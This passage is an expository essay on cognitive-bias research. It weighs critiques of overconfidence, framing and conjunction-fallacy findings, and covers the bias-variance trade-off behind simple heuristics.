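| Average confidence above accuracy | Over a whole quiz, confidence averages 67% and accuracy 53% |
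| Thinking oneself better than average | 93% of American drivers rate themselves above average |
| Ranges that are too narrow | People are 90% sure that their range contains the length of the Nile, and about half the ranges do |

In the usual experiment on miscalibration, people answer two-choice questions and state their confidence in each answer, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. Researchers sort the answers by stated confidence and calculate the share that is correct at each level. Here the sorting variable, stated confidence, is the noisy one, so noise alone is enough to flatten the line that plots accuracy against confidence.

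Someone who judges her chances perfectly can still look biased if she makes random errors when reporting her confidence. Suppose half her answers have a 70% chance of being right and half have a 90% chance, and her reports are 10 points too high or too low, equally often. She looks overconfident when she reports 100%, because those answers all have a 90% chance of being right, and underconfident when she reports 60%, because those all have a 70% chance. Across all her answers, average confidence and accuracy are both 80%.

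In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) used random error to explain why some studies had found people too cautious and others had found them too sure. Researchers running the poker-chip experiments of the 1960s grouped judgments by the correct probability and found too much caution, while those running quiz studies grouped them by stated confidence and found too much certainty. Random error can produce both patterns from the same judgments, partly because an error at the top of the scale can only lower the answer. Gigerenzer reports that when researchers reanalysed existing data by grouping it both ways, regression to the mean accounted for most or all of the apparent overconfidence. On questions that everyone got right, average confidence was only about 90%.

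Miscalibration of this kind still matters to anyone who acts on the estimates. The surgeon in Kahneman and Tversky's example was right in only 75% of the cases in which she said 99%. Even if her error were entirely random, a patient who heard "99%" would need to assume a lower probability. But the patient could not conclude that she was generally overconfident, because she might be right more than 60% of the time when she said 60%.

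Harvey (1997) objected that those who call overconfidence a regression effect seem to mean something different from what cognitive psychologists set out to explain. The objection is fair when *average* confidence exceeds accuracy. Random errors largely cancel out in an average, as they did for the woman in the example, so the gap needs another explanation.

### Trick questions

New York is further south than Rome, but most people say the opposite because Rome is warmer. Temperature is usually a good guide to latitude, and a quiz-setter is likely to choose this pair because it is an exception. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) proposed that people answer such questions with the best clue they have, and that their confidence matches how often the clue works in everyday life. When only one of two large West German cities had a football team in the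 top division, that city was the bigger one 91% of the time. Someone who relies on this clue should be 91% confident, and will be right that often unless somebody has selected the questions.

The researchers tested this on 80 students at the University of Konstanz. One set of questions came from an earlier general-knowledge quiz. For the other, they drew 25 West German cities at random from the 65 with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked which was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. Confidence on the quiz averaged 66.7% and accuracy 52.9%, a gap of almost 14 points. There was almost no gap on the city questions. When students were completely confident, they were right 72% of the time on the quiz and 91% of the time on the city questions.

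After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. On the quiz, their estimates were too low by only about one answer. Gigerenzer took this as evidence that overconfidence disappears when people think in frequencies instead of the probability that a single answer is right.

Kahneman and Tversky were unimpressed, noting that earlier studies had already found the difference and that their own theory predicted it (quoted in Collins, *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*). They had long distinguished an inside view, in which people consider the details of one case, from an outside view, in which they treat it as one of many similar cases. They argued that people favour the inside view and so give too little weight to relevant statistics. They also insisted that judgments of frequency can be badly biased. The city questions support this claim, since students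 underestimated their scores by about nine answers in 50. Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted this error because they thought students would expect the usual tricky quiz.

The quiz results contain a stronger argument for Kahneman and Tversky's side. An average confidence of 66.7% across 50 answers implies about 33 correct answers, yet the students expected only about 25. They apparently knew that people do worse than they expect on quizzes like this one, and used that knowledge to estimate their total but not to judge each answer. Gigerenzer and colleagues reply that confidence in a single answer and a frequency over many answers are different things, which the mind estimates from different experience. That may explain the mismatch, but a student betting on each answer would still do better by using the lower figure, about 50%.

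Another objection was that the city questions were much easier than the quiz. People are generally more overconfident on hard questions. In 1992 Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky asked people to compare American states and found overconfidence again. Accuracy was 68% for questions about population, 51% for voting rates and 49% for education levels.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, assembled results from 130 separate groups of participants. (Gigerenzer calls them 130 studies, but some studies supplied more than one group.)

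| Questions | Groups | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by researchers | 95 | 73% | 64% | 9 |
| Drawn at random from a defined set | 35 | 73% | 72% | 1 |

Confidence was the same in both rows and only accuracy changed, as the 1991 theory predicts. To address the objection about difficulty, Juslin and colleagues then compared hard sets of selected and random questions, both with 65% accuracy. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 10 points on the selected questions and 5 on the random ones. Selection therefore matters even when difficulty is equal, but some overconfidence remains on hard questions picked at random.

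Part of the remaining effect of difficulty on overconfidence is an artefact. People who are guessing cannot report less than 50% confidence, so random errors in their reports can only make them look too sure. Juslin and colleagues estimate that this alone would create about 6 percentage points of overconfidence on questions that people get right half the time, compared with about 12 in the trend for randomly selected questions. An unlucky choice of questions also lowers measured accuracy, which makes the set look harder and the participants look more overconfident. After correcting their own laboratory's data for both problems, the researchers could no longer distinguish the effect of difficulty from zero.

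These results make it hard to argue that people are generally too sure of their knowledge, but they do not rule out overconfidence about particular tasks. Collins reports that professional golfers typically believe they sink about 75% of six-foot putts, but they actually sink about 55%. Trick questions cannot explain this overestimate, and random error would make some golfers guess too low and others too high.

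### Rank and precision

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, separated three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's performance, overrating one's rank among other people, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. The first two tend to move in opposite directions. People overestimate their performance on hard tasks but think they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their performance but think they did better than others.

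Moore and Healy argue that people know little about their own results and even less about other people's, so they move both guesses toward what they expected beforehand. Suppose students expect to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it turns out to be very hard and everyone scores 2. A student might guess 3 for herself and 4 for the others. She has overestimated her own score and underrated her rank, but both guesses are reasonable given what she knows.

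The belief that one is better than average is therefore poor evidence of a general bias, and it may even be true. If two drivers in ten have one accident each and the rest have none, the average is 0.2 accidents and eight of the ten drivers have fewer than average. Gigerenzer cites American statistics in which about 80% of drivers had fewer accidents than the average. Collins reports that 25% of high-school seniors put themselves in the top 1% for getting along with others. A skewed distribution cannot explain this, since only 1% can be in the top 1% on any single ranking. But the students may have ranked themselves on different things, because "getting along with others" can mean being popular, being kind or avoiding quarrels, and each student may have picked the meaning that suited them.

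Of the three forms of overconfidence, excessive precision has the strongest evidence of being a real bias. Moore and Healy found it more persistent than the other two, and random error cannot easily produce a gap as large as the one in the Nile example. If errors follow a bell curve, ranges that contain the truth half the time would have to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. If people knew the right width but randomly doubled it for half their ranges and halved it for the rest, about 79% of the ranges would still contain the truth.

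Gigerenzer points out that researchers have reversed the effect within the same person, and he suspects it has a rational explanation. If so, asking differently may produce better ranges, but people who rely on the narrow ones will still find the true value outside them too often.

Economic forecasts avoid the problem of trick questions, which might account for some of the failures in quizzes. In 2013 Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey reported that American financial executives' 80% ranges for stock-market returns contained the actual return only 36% of the time. The executives were all forecasting the same market, so a few unusual years could have made most of them wrong at once. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore (2024) found that professional economic forecasters, in a survey covering several decades, were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time.

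## Framing, the Linda problem and what people take a question to mean

People can also look biased because they have answered a different question from the one the researcher had in mind. Critics raise this objection to two of the most famous demonstrations of irrationality. In one, people switch their preference between two public health programmes when the researcher describes the outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved. In the other, most people think a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible under the laws of probability. The critics say that participants in both experiments inferred more than the words literally said, as people do in ordinary conversation. There is good evidence that people do this with simple descriptions such as survival rates, but recent experiments suggest that it explains only part of the first result,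 and the second has been hard to explain this way from the start.

### What a speaker's wording gives away

Tversky and Kahneman held that rational choice requires description invariance, meaning that logically equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. Two statements are logically equivalent if neither can be true without the other. "90% of patients are alive after five years" and "10% are dead" are logically equivalent, so people who would accept surgery after hearing the first but refuse it after hearing the second seem to contradict themselves.

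In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie found a gap in this argument. A patient knows the survival rate only through what her doctor says, and "the doctor said 90% alive" is not logically equivalent to "the doctor said 10% dead". If doctors tend to use the two phrases in different situations, the choice of phrase is evidence about the situation. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage. They propose a weaker rule, under which two descriptions must lead to the same choice only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from which one the speaker uses.

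They demonstrated the idea with dice. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white, and others had one with five black and one white. When each colour came up three times, 83% of those whose die had one black side said how often *black* had come up, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention the colour that had appeared more often than they expected.

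A listener can use Bayes' rule to work backwards. Suppose she thinks both dice are equally likely and hears that "black came up three out of six times". The probability that the die had only one black side is then

0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) = 0.70

If she hears that "white came up three out of six times", it is

0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64) = 0.21

The two reports are logically equivalent, but they justify very different beliefs about the die.

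In 2003, McKenzie and Nelson found the same habit in descriptions of medical treatment. According to Gigerenzer, between 80% and 94% of speakers described a treatment by its survival rate when fewer patients survived without it. When more patients survived without it, they chose the mortality rate more often. Listeners could also infer from the wording whether more or fewer patients survived without the treatment. A heart patient who hears "90% alive" therefore has some reason to think that surgery improves her chances. Gigerenzer adds that American doctors may prefer to hint because they fear malpractice suits if they recommend a treatment openly.

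People pick up such hints without noticing. In another of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants had one full cup of water and one empty cup. The experimenter asked them to pour water from one to the other and then to put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Both cups now held the same amount, but participants who heard "half-empty" were more likely to put down the cup that had been full. The same thing happened with quarters and three-quarters, and few participants guessed what the experiment was about. *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?* (Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues, 2018) reports that speakers follow the same pattern. They tend to call a 500 ml glass "half full" if the water has risen to 250 ml and "half empty" if it has fallen to that level.

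Wording can reveal an opinion as well as an expectation. Sher and McKenzie had participants read about a research team and then describe it to a supervisor. Some read about leaders in their field who took on very difficult projects, and others read about an utterly incompetent team. Both teams had the same success rate, but participants who read about the leaders were much more likely to report how often the team succeeded rather than how often it failed.

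None of this proves that listeners respond to framing because of the leaked information. The traditional explanation, as Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it, is that people prefer "75% lean" beef to "25% fat" beef because "lean" has more pleasant associations. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, reports that most researchers favour this explanation. He also cites evidence that the effect shrinks or disappears when people can try the product. Information leakage could explain this, since a shopper who has tasted the beef doesn't need a hint from the label, but the taste might also outweigh the associations. The experiments on speakers do show that a sensible listener would respond to the wording, so finding that patients respond to it does not by itself show that they are making a mistake.

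### The Asian disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known framing experiment in 1981. Participants imagined that the United States was preparing for "an unusual Asian disease" that would otherwise kill 600 people, and they chose between two programmes. One group read about gains:

- Sure programme: 200 people will be saved.
- Gamble: a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 people and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody.

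The other group read about losses:

- Sure programme: 400 people will die.
- Gamble: a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 will.

The sure programme attracted 72% of the first group and 22% of the second. Every option leaves 200 survivors on average. Under expected utility theory, a person can prefer either programme, depending on how much value they put on each additional life, but their preference cannot change with the wording. If the loss wording made nobody switch towards the sure programme, half of the participants would have changed their choice with the wording, 22% would have chosen the sure programme under both wordings, and 28% would have chosen the gamble under both.

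Kahneman and Tversky explained the switch with prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options. It assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life matters less the further the outcome is from that point. On this account, the word "saved" makes people count gains from 600 deaths, while "die" makes them count losses from none. A square-root curve is a simple way to illustrate the effect. Saving 200 people for certain is worth √200 = 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth √600 / 3 = 8.2, so the sure programme is better. Losing 400 people for certain is worth −√400 = −20, while a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth −√600 × 2/3 = −16.3, so the gamble is better.

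Researchers have replicated the experiment hundreds of times. Kühberger reports that in meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, variations in the task changed the size of the effect but did not eliminate it.

Information leakage might contribute here too. In a preliminary experiment, Sher and McKenzie gave participants full descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If speakers are evenly split between the two programmes, a listener who hears "400 people will die" can be 73% sure that the speaker favours the gamble.

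This is weaker support than the surgery case provides. A doctor knows things about the operation that the patient doesn't, but participants in the disease problem are told to assume that the estimates are exact, so the speaker's preference adds nothing to what they know about the consequences. The speakers also tended to describe the gamble in terms of both the lives it might save and the lives it might lose, while the standard problem describes it to one group only in terms of lives saved and to the other only in terms of lives lost. Sher and McKenzie wrote that "we do not know" whether important information leaks in such problems.

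### Completing the description

Gigerenzer relies on a different explanation. The text gives both outcomes of the gamble but only half the outcome of the sure programme. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean that *at least* 200 will be saved. Likewise, "400 people will die" could mean that at least 400 will. The sure programme would then be better than the gamble in the first version and worse in the second, so a reader would be right to switch from the programme to the gamble.

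Prospect theory gives no reason why stating both outcomes of the sure option should matter, as long as one version is still worded in terms of saving and the other in terms of dying. Anton Kühberger in 1995 and David Mandel in 2001 tested this by completing the sure option ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"). The framing effect disappeared, as it did in several later studies. Gigerenzer concluded that the incomplete description "alone drives the entire effect".

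Researchers have since varied both options. The table shows what they usually found, based on the review of earlier work in DeKay (2026). The score comes from a rule that Michael DeKay and S. Dou proposed. A description gets +1 if it mentions only the good part of an outcome, −1 if it mentions only the bad part, and 0 if it mentions both. The pull towards the gamble is the gamble's number minus the sure programme's number. The score is the pull in the loss version minus the pull in the gain version, divided by two. In the original problem, the pull is 0 − 1 = −1 for gains and 0 − (−1) = 1 for losses, so the score is (1 − (−1)) / 2 = 1.

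| Version | Sure programme (gains / losses) | Gamble (gains / losses) | Score | Usual framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 saved / 400 die | Both outcomes | 1 | Standard |
| Complete | 200 saved, 400 not saved / 200 do not die, 400 die | Both outcomes | 0 | None |
| Negated | 400 not saved / 200 do not die | Both outcomes | −1 | Reversed |
| Gamble without its zero outcome | 200 saved / 400 die | 1/3 chance 600 saved / 2/3 chance 600 die | 0 | None |
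| Gamble with only its zero outcome | 200 saved / 400 die | 2/3 chance none saved / 1/3 chance none die | 2 | Larger |

The rule predicts every row, which prospect theory cannot do because it does not specify how people treat phrases such as "400 people will not be saved". But the rule also suggests a less flattering explanation than Gigerenzer's. People might simply like an option more when they read about its good side, without inferring anything about the people left unmentioned. Gigerenzer presented the completed version as a test between logical error and intelligent inference, but completing the description would remove the effect under this explanation too.

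Adding the word "exactly" helps separate the two explanations. "Exactly 200 people will be saved" rules out more being saved, but still mentions only the people saved, not those who die. Mandel tried this with about 38 people in each group. With the original wording, 58% chose the sure programme when the outcomes were described as gains and 26% when they were described as losses. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved from 32 points to 16, but the reduction was not statistically significant.

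In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the study with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly" added. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in a yearly classroom version. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die. That 38-point gap is larger than the one Mandel found with the original wording.

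Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) instead trained participants to fill in whatever the descriptions left out, and again the framing effect persisted. Valerie Reyna's theory is that people reduce the options to their gist. They compare "some people will be saved" with "some or none will be saved" and prefer the first, then compare "some will die" with "some or none will die" and prefer the second. DeKay concludes from the whole group of studies that a one-sided ambiguity may be enough to produce a framing effect but does not seem to be necessary.

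Until recently, critics could point out that framing effects vanished when the text itself described both options completely. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested 81 pairings of gain and loss descriptions on 906 online participants and 521 students. The effect ranged from reversed to amplified, depending largely on which parts of the outcomes the descriptions mentioned. Yet the online participants also showed a framing effect when both options were described completely. Only 97 people in the experiment saw those versions, so the result could have been due to chance.

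DeKay therefore ran a larger experiment, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, with 1,697 American adults, 477 of whom saw complete descriptions. Each participant chose between a sure option and a gamble in four scenarios, about an infectious disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. DeKay also varied which option came first, because earlier work suggested that always listing the sure option first could enlarge the framing effect. Framing still influenced the choices of people who saw complete descriptions. He had chosen a sample size that gave an 84% chance of detecting a small effect, which a study with 38 people per group would usually miss.

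Missing information explains much of the framing effect, but not all of it. Changing what the descriptions mention can cancel or reverse the effect, which is a serious problem for prospect theory's explanation. But reading "200" as "at least 200" cannot be the main reason for the effect, because it remains strong when participants know that the number is exact.

DeKay suggests that a negated phrase has less force than a direct one. If "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "400 people will die", the complete gain version still sounds better than the complete loss version. This idea fits his data and the earlier experiment, but he did not preregister it, so it needs its own test. It would not affect Gigerenzer's advice that doctors say "90% of patients are alive and 10% are dead", because that sentence describes both outcomes directly and has no separate gain and loss versions.

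### Linda the bank teller

In the Linda problem, participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in antinuclear demonstrations. Participants then choose whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller "and is active in the feminist movement".

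In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, 85% of participants who saw just these two options chose the second, according to Collins. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman called the error the conjunction fallacy. They thought people judged probability by resemblance, and Linda sounds much more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller.

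Gigerenzer replied that the words have other meanings. Suppose that 100 women fit Linda's description, that five of them are bank tellers, and that four of those five are feminists. As Tversky and Kahneman meant the question, the probability is 5% for "bank teller" and 4% for "feminist bank teller". But "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" can also mean that if she is a bank teller, she is a feminist, which has a probability of 80%. "Probable" can also mean "plausible", a sense that the Oxford English Dictionary lists, and Linda's story is more plausible if she has kept her politics. Gigerenzer also observed that people can get the right answer under Tversky and Kahneman's rule without reading the description of Linda. In conversation, people assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason, so participants may have interpreted the question in a way that made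 her past relevant.

Tversky and Kahneman had considered some of these possibilities. They tried several versions of the problem and asked whether participants took "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is *not* a feminist, in which case "bank teller and feminist" could be the more probable option. People also broke the conjunction rule when they bet on sequences of dice rolls, an error that is hard to attribute to a character sketch or a second meaning of "probable".

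Gigerenzer's best-known evidence comes from asking about numbers of people. He wrote in 1996 that the fallacy "largely disappears" when the problem says that 100 people fit Linda's description and asks how many are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. He argued that resemblance could not explain this, since Linda resembles a feminist bank teller equally in both versions.

Kahneman and Tversky answered that they had discovered the effect themselves. In 1983 they had told participants about a health survey of 100 men and asked how many had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. Only 25% of participants gave a higher number for the second group, compared with 65% when the questions asked for percentages. Putting the question about older men first lowered the error rate from 25% to 11%. Gigerenzer conceded that they had been first, but complained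 that they had never mentioned the result in about four pages of discussion.

The heart-attack question was about the percentage of men in a survey, so it did not depend on the meaning of "probable" and concerned a group of people, not one person. Yet 65% of participants still got it wrong. Gigerenzer's two alternative meanings may explain some of the answers about Linda, but they cannot explain this result. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people start with resemblance or a similar shortcut, then correct the answer if they notice that one group lies inside the other, which is easier to see when they are counting men.

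If people avoid the conjunction error because something prompts them to compare the groups, the error should return when nothing does. Kahneman and Tversky tested this in 1996 by asking Stanford students to estimate how many of 1,000 women like Linda were in various occupations. Of the 36 students who estimated both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule, meaning they estimated no more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. The other students saw only one of the two categories, and the 31 who estimated feminist bank tellers gave significantly higher numbers than the 33 who estimated bank tellers.

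Gigerenzer answered that no single student in the separate groups had been inconsistent. He was right, and consistency was the original standard for the Linda problem. But the students were estimating a quantity, so accuracy is also a fair standard. There cannot be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers among the 1,000 women, so at least one group's estimates must have been systematically wrong. A defender could still argue that students took the question about feminist bank tellers as a hint that there are quite a few of them. That is possible, but it needs evidence, whereas Kahneman and Tversky had predicted the result from resemblance.

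Gigerenzer's defence works less well for an experiment in which the same people answered both questions. They estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of text had *n* as their sixth letter and, later in the questionnaire, how many ended in *ing*. Every seven-letter word that ends in *ing* has *n* as its sixth letter, but the median estimate for *ing* words was nearly three times as high. Gigerenzer argued that this was not inconsistent either, because participants had done other tasks in between. Collins rightly thinks this stretches the defence too far. People may contradict an earlier answer because they have forgotten it, but the two answers still cannot both be correct. Participants were also estimating frequencies, which shows that asking for numbers does not prevent the error unless people notice how the groups are related.

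### Does it make sense to speak of Linda's probability?

Gigerenzer's more fundamental objection drew on the mathematician Richard von Mises, who held that probabilities are frequencies within a defined group, so one particular person's "probability of death" has no meaning. Someone might be a smoker, a 40-year-old and a cyclist. Each of these groups has its own death rate, and none of those rates is *the* probability that this person will die. On this view, nothing people say about Linda alone can break a law of probability. Gigerenzer accepted that rating the conjunction as more probable than one of its parts is an error if probability is a degree of belief, as Bayesians such as Bruno de Finetti hold.

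Kahneman and Tversky replied that any individual is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and that most people consider this true, not meaningless. Gigerenzer answered that if the patient is already close to death, a sensible listener may take the question to be whether he will die this week or later in the year, which makes "this week" a good answer. He also found it puzzling that researchers should use people's intuitions to support a norm that those intuitions supposedly violate. But people often accept a rule and then break it in a particular case. Someone can agree that a part is never larger than the whole and still overlook that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers.

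A choice between bets shows what is wrong with preferring the conjunction, whatever one's philosophy of probability. Suppose one ticket pays $10 if Linda is a bank teller and another pays $10 if she is a feminist bank teller. The first pays whenever the second does, and also pays if she is a bank teller but not a feminist. Comparing them requires no numbers and no reference group. A follower of von Mises could refuse to say which statement is more probable, but would have no reason to take the second ticket. Bets also make it clearer what people mean. A participant who calls the feminist bank teller more "probable" in the sense of plausible should still take the first ticket, while one who takes the second has made a mistake under either theory.

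### When a charitable reading counts as evidence

With enough ingenuity, a defender can find a sensible interpretation of almost any odd answer. Hertwig and Ortmann describe the general problem in *The Cognitive Illusion Controversy*. Every experiment tests a theory together with background assumptions, such as how participants understand the instructions. If the result contradicts the theory, a researcher can always blame the assumptions.

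Gigerenzer cites a study in which experienced intelligence officers showed larger framing effects than college students. The researchers considered this a surprising form of irrationality, but someone who thinks attention to wording is a skill could say that the officers were better listeners. The size of the effect is consistent with both interpretations, so deciding between them requires separate evidence of what the officers inferred.

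*On glasses half full or half empty* argues that researchers can ask whether a choice is rational only after they have fixed a rational interpretation of the options. That is the right order, but if researchers infer the interpretation from the choice itself, no choice could count as a mistake. They can instead ask participants what they understood, or remove the basis for the proposed interpretation and see whether the effect goes away. Mandel did both for the disease problem. People often read "200" as "at least 200" when the description was incomplete, but in the larger replication the framing effect remained even when the word "exactly" ruled out that reading.

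Kahneman and Tversky's explanations have to meet the same demand. When Gigerenzer objected that their heuristics were too vague, they replied that much good psychology fails to specify its conditions so fully. Their prediction about separate groups of students could have failed, which made it a real test. But the claim that people correct themselves when the relation between two categories is "transparent" predicts little unless researchers can tell beforehand which questions will make it transparent.

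Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested information leakage in six preregistered experiments with 1,211 participants. If people treat a speaker's wording as advice, they should pay less attention to it when the speaker is competing with them or had little freedom to choose the words. Competition reduced the framing effect whether the same people saw both wordings or different people saw each. Limiting the speaker's choice reduced it only occasionally, mostly when the same people saw both. Participants evidently considered whether the speaker wanted to help them, but they often gave weight to words that the speaker had hardly been free to choose.

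## Why a biased method can make fewer errors

Sometimes the benchmark is correct and people have understood the question, yet their answers still lean in one direction. Their bias is real, but the method that produces it may be better than any unbiased method they could have used. The doctor reading mammograms had good reason to lean towards "possible cancer", because missing a cancer is worse than ordering a needless test. A biased method can also be better when errors in both directions are equally bad, because unbiased methods are often more erratic.

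### Bias, variance and the amount of data

Suppose one bathroom scale reads 2 kg too high or 2 kg too low, equally often. It is unbiased, and its average squared error is 4. A second scale is either exactly right or 2 kg too high, equally often. It has a bias of 1 kg, but its average squared error is only 2. Someone who can step on a scale only once should prefer the second scale.

The general rule follows from splitting the error in two. If T is the true value, E an estimate and m the average estimate, then E − T = (E − m) + (m − T). Squaring both sides and averaging leaves two terms, because E − m averages zero and the cross term disappears:

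expected squared error = bias² + variance

The bias is m − T, and the variance is the average of (E − m)². Adding the squared bias to the variance gives an error of 0 + 4 = 4 for the first scale and 1² + 1 = 2 for the second. When the target fluctuates unpredictably, as the weather does, a third term, noise, adds error that no method can remove.

Averaging several readings reduces the variance but not the bias. After n readings, the unbiased scale's error is 4/n and the biased scale's is 1 + 1/n. The errors are equal at three readings, and from the fourth onwards the unbiased scale is better. Anyone who knew that the biased scale read 1 kg high on average would subtract it. The trade-off matters when data are scarce and nobody knows the size of the bias.

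### Simple rules against complex models

Brighton and Gigerenzer illustrate the trade-off with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They repeatedly drew 50 days at random, fitted curves to those days, and used each curve to estimate the temperature on the other days. The simplest curve was a straight line, and the most flexible had 13 adjustable numbers. As the curves became more flexible, they fitted the 50 days more closely, but their error on the other days first fell and then rose. A straight line is badly biased because it cannot rise in summer and fall again in winter. A very flexible curve follows chance variations in the 50 days, so another 50 days would produce a different curve.

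Retailers have a similar problem in working out which customers have left for good. The Pareto/NBD model uses purchase records to estimate how often customers buy and how quickly they drop out. A simpler "hiatus rule" counts customers as gone once they have bought nothing for a set period, such as nine months. In 2008 Wübben and Wangenheim fitted the model to 40 weeks of purchases and tested both methods on the next 40 weeks. The hiatus rule used cut-offs that experienced managers had recommended.

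| Industry | Correct with hiatus rule | Correct with Pareto/NBD model |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 83% | 75% |
| Airline | 77% | 74% |
| Music | 77% | 77% |

Brighton and Gigerenzer attribute the hiatus rule's success to low variance, since the rule has only one number to set. That is plausible, but managers chose the number from experience, so the rule benefited from knowledge that was not built into the model.

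Comparisons are more informative when every method learns from the same data. *Homo Heuristicus*, by Gigerenzer and Brighton, describes tests of a rule called take-the-best on 20 data sets, covering questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. To decide which of two cities is larger, for example, the rule checks clues one at a time, such as whether each city has a top football team. It starts with the clue that is most often right and stops at the first one on which the cities differ. Multiple regression, the usual statistical method, weighs all the clues together. Regression fitted the known cases best, but take-the-best was more accurate on new ones, even though it used an average of only 2.4 clues against regression's 7.7. Tallying, which counts the clues on each side without weighing them, also beat regression on new cases. When the researchers asked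 audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

Brighton and Gigerenzer later tested take-the-best against stronger competitors, including a neural network, on 83 German cities. Take-the-best was the most accurate at nearly every sample size. They also tested a "greedy" version of the rule, which ranks each clue by how well it works on the cases that earlier clues have left undecided. The greedy version fits known cases better, but it predicted new ones less well. Simplicity cannot explain this difference, because both versions have the same form and are equally simple. The greedy version estimates its later rankings from fewer cases, so those rankings vary more from sample to sample. Low variance therefore matters more than simplicity, and forecasters can also reduce variance by averaging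 several complex models.

### When the advantage disappears

A burglar in Baltimore County, Maryland, committed 15 burglaries while living at one address. Brighton (2020), in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, compared two ways of guessing where he lived. The simpler method took the average position of the crimes. The other calculated a probability for every spot on the map, assuming that burglars offend less often the further they are from home. With all 15 crimes, the probability model was almost exactly right and the simpler method was about 1.5 km off. But when Brighton gave both methods random selections of fewer than nine crimes, the simpler method was closer on average.

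The exact crossover point means little, because it comes from one burglar and every selection came from the same 15 crimes, so the variance of both methods had to shrink to zero as the selections grew toward all 15. The formula does predict the direction of the result, because more data reduce variance and leave bias as the main source of error. Brighton chose his examples to show why variance matters and does not argue that simple models are always more accurate.

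Large samples help most when the environment is stable. After regulators change the rules, banks may fail for reasons absent from past records, and a model fitted closely to those records may mislead. A simple rule can also fail when the environment changes. For example, a nine-month cut-off would misclassify customers who started shopping once a year.

Early research found that tallying did well when the clues explained no more than half of the variation in the outcome, when the clues were correlated, and when there were at most ten cases per clue. Gigerenzer and Brighton use the term "ecological rationality" for this kind of fit between a way of deciding and its environment. For example, a baseball fielder can catch a ball by fixing his gaze on it and adjusting his running speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. He doesn't need to know anything about wind or spin, but the simplest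 version of this heuristic works only if the ball is already high in the air.

Researchers can easily misjudge which environment suits a heuristic. Brighton and Gigerenzer found that take-the-best did worse than its greedy version when it had to learn from small samples in an artificial environment where each clue outweighed all the later ones combined. Researchers had long expected take-the-best to do well in such environments, since it ignores the later clues anyway. It did better than the greedy version where all the clues were equally reliable. Someone who defends a bias as ecologically rational therefore needs to test the heuristic in the environment where people use it. They also need evidence that people use the heuristic at all, because the computer comparisons show only how well it would work.

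### Imagining the worst

In those comparisons, using more information could make predictions worse even when the information was free. Resource rationality is a different defence of bias. It applies when more thought would improve a decision but would cost more than the improvement is worth. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a person as the one with the highest value of

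expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort

They do not suppose that people calculate this. Evolution, learning or imitation may have provided a heuristic that does well by this measure.

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) apply the idea to the availability heuristic in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making*. They assume that people judge a risky action by imagining a few of its possible outcomes, and ask which outcomes a person with little time should imagine.

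One example is Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, where the thrill of surviving has a utility of 1 and dying has a utility of minus one billion. Someone who imagines each outcome in proportion to its probability will think of survival five times out of six. To be 99.99% sure of thinking of death at least once, they would have to imagine the game 51 times, since (5/6)⁵¹ is just under 0.0001. For a disaster with a probability of one in a million, they would have to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have even a 50% chance of considering it.

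The alternative is to imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by the size of the gain or loss. Death then has a weight of 1/6 × 1,000,000,000 and survival a weight of 5/6 × 1, so the person will almost certainly think of death first and need only that one thought to decline the game.

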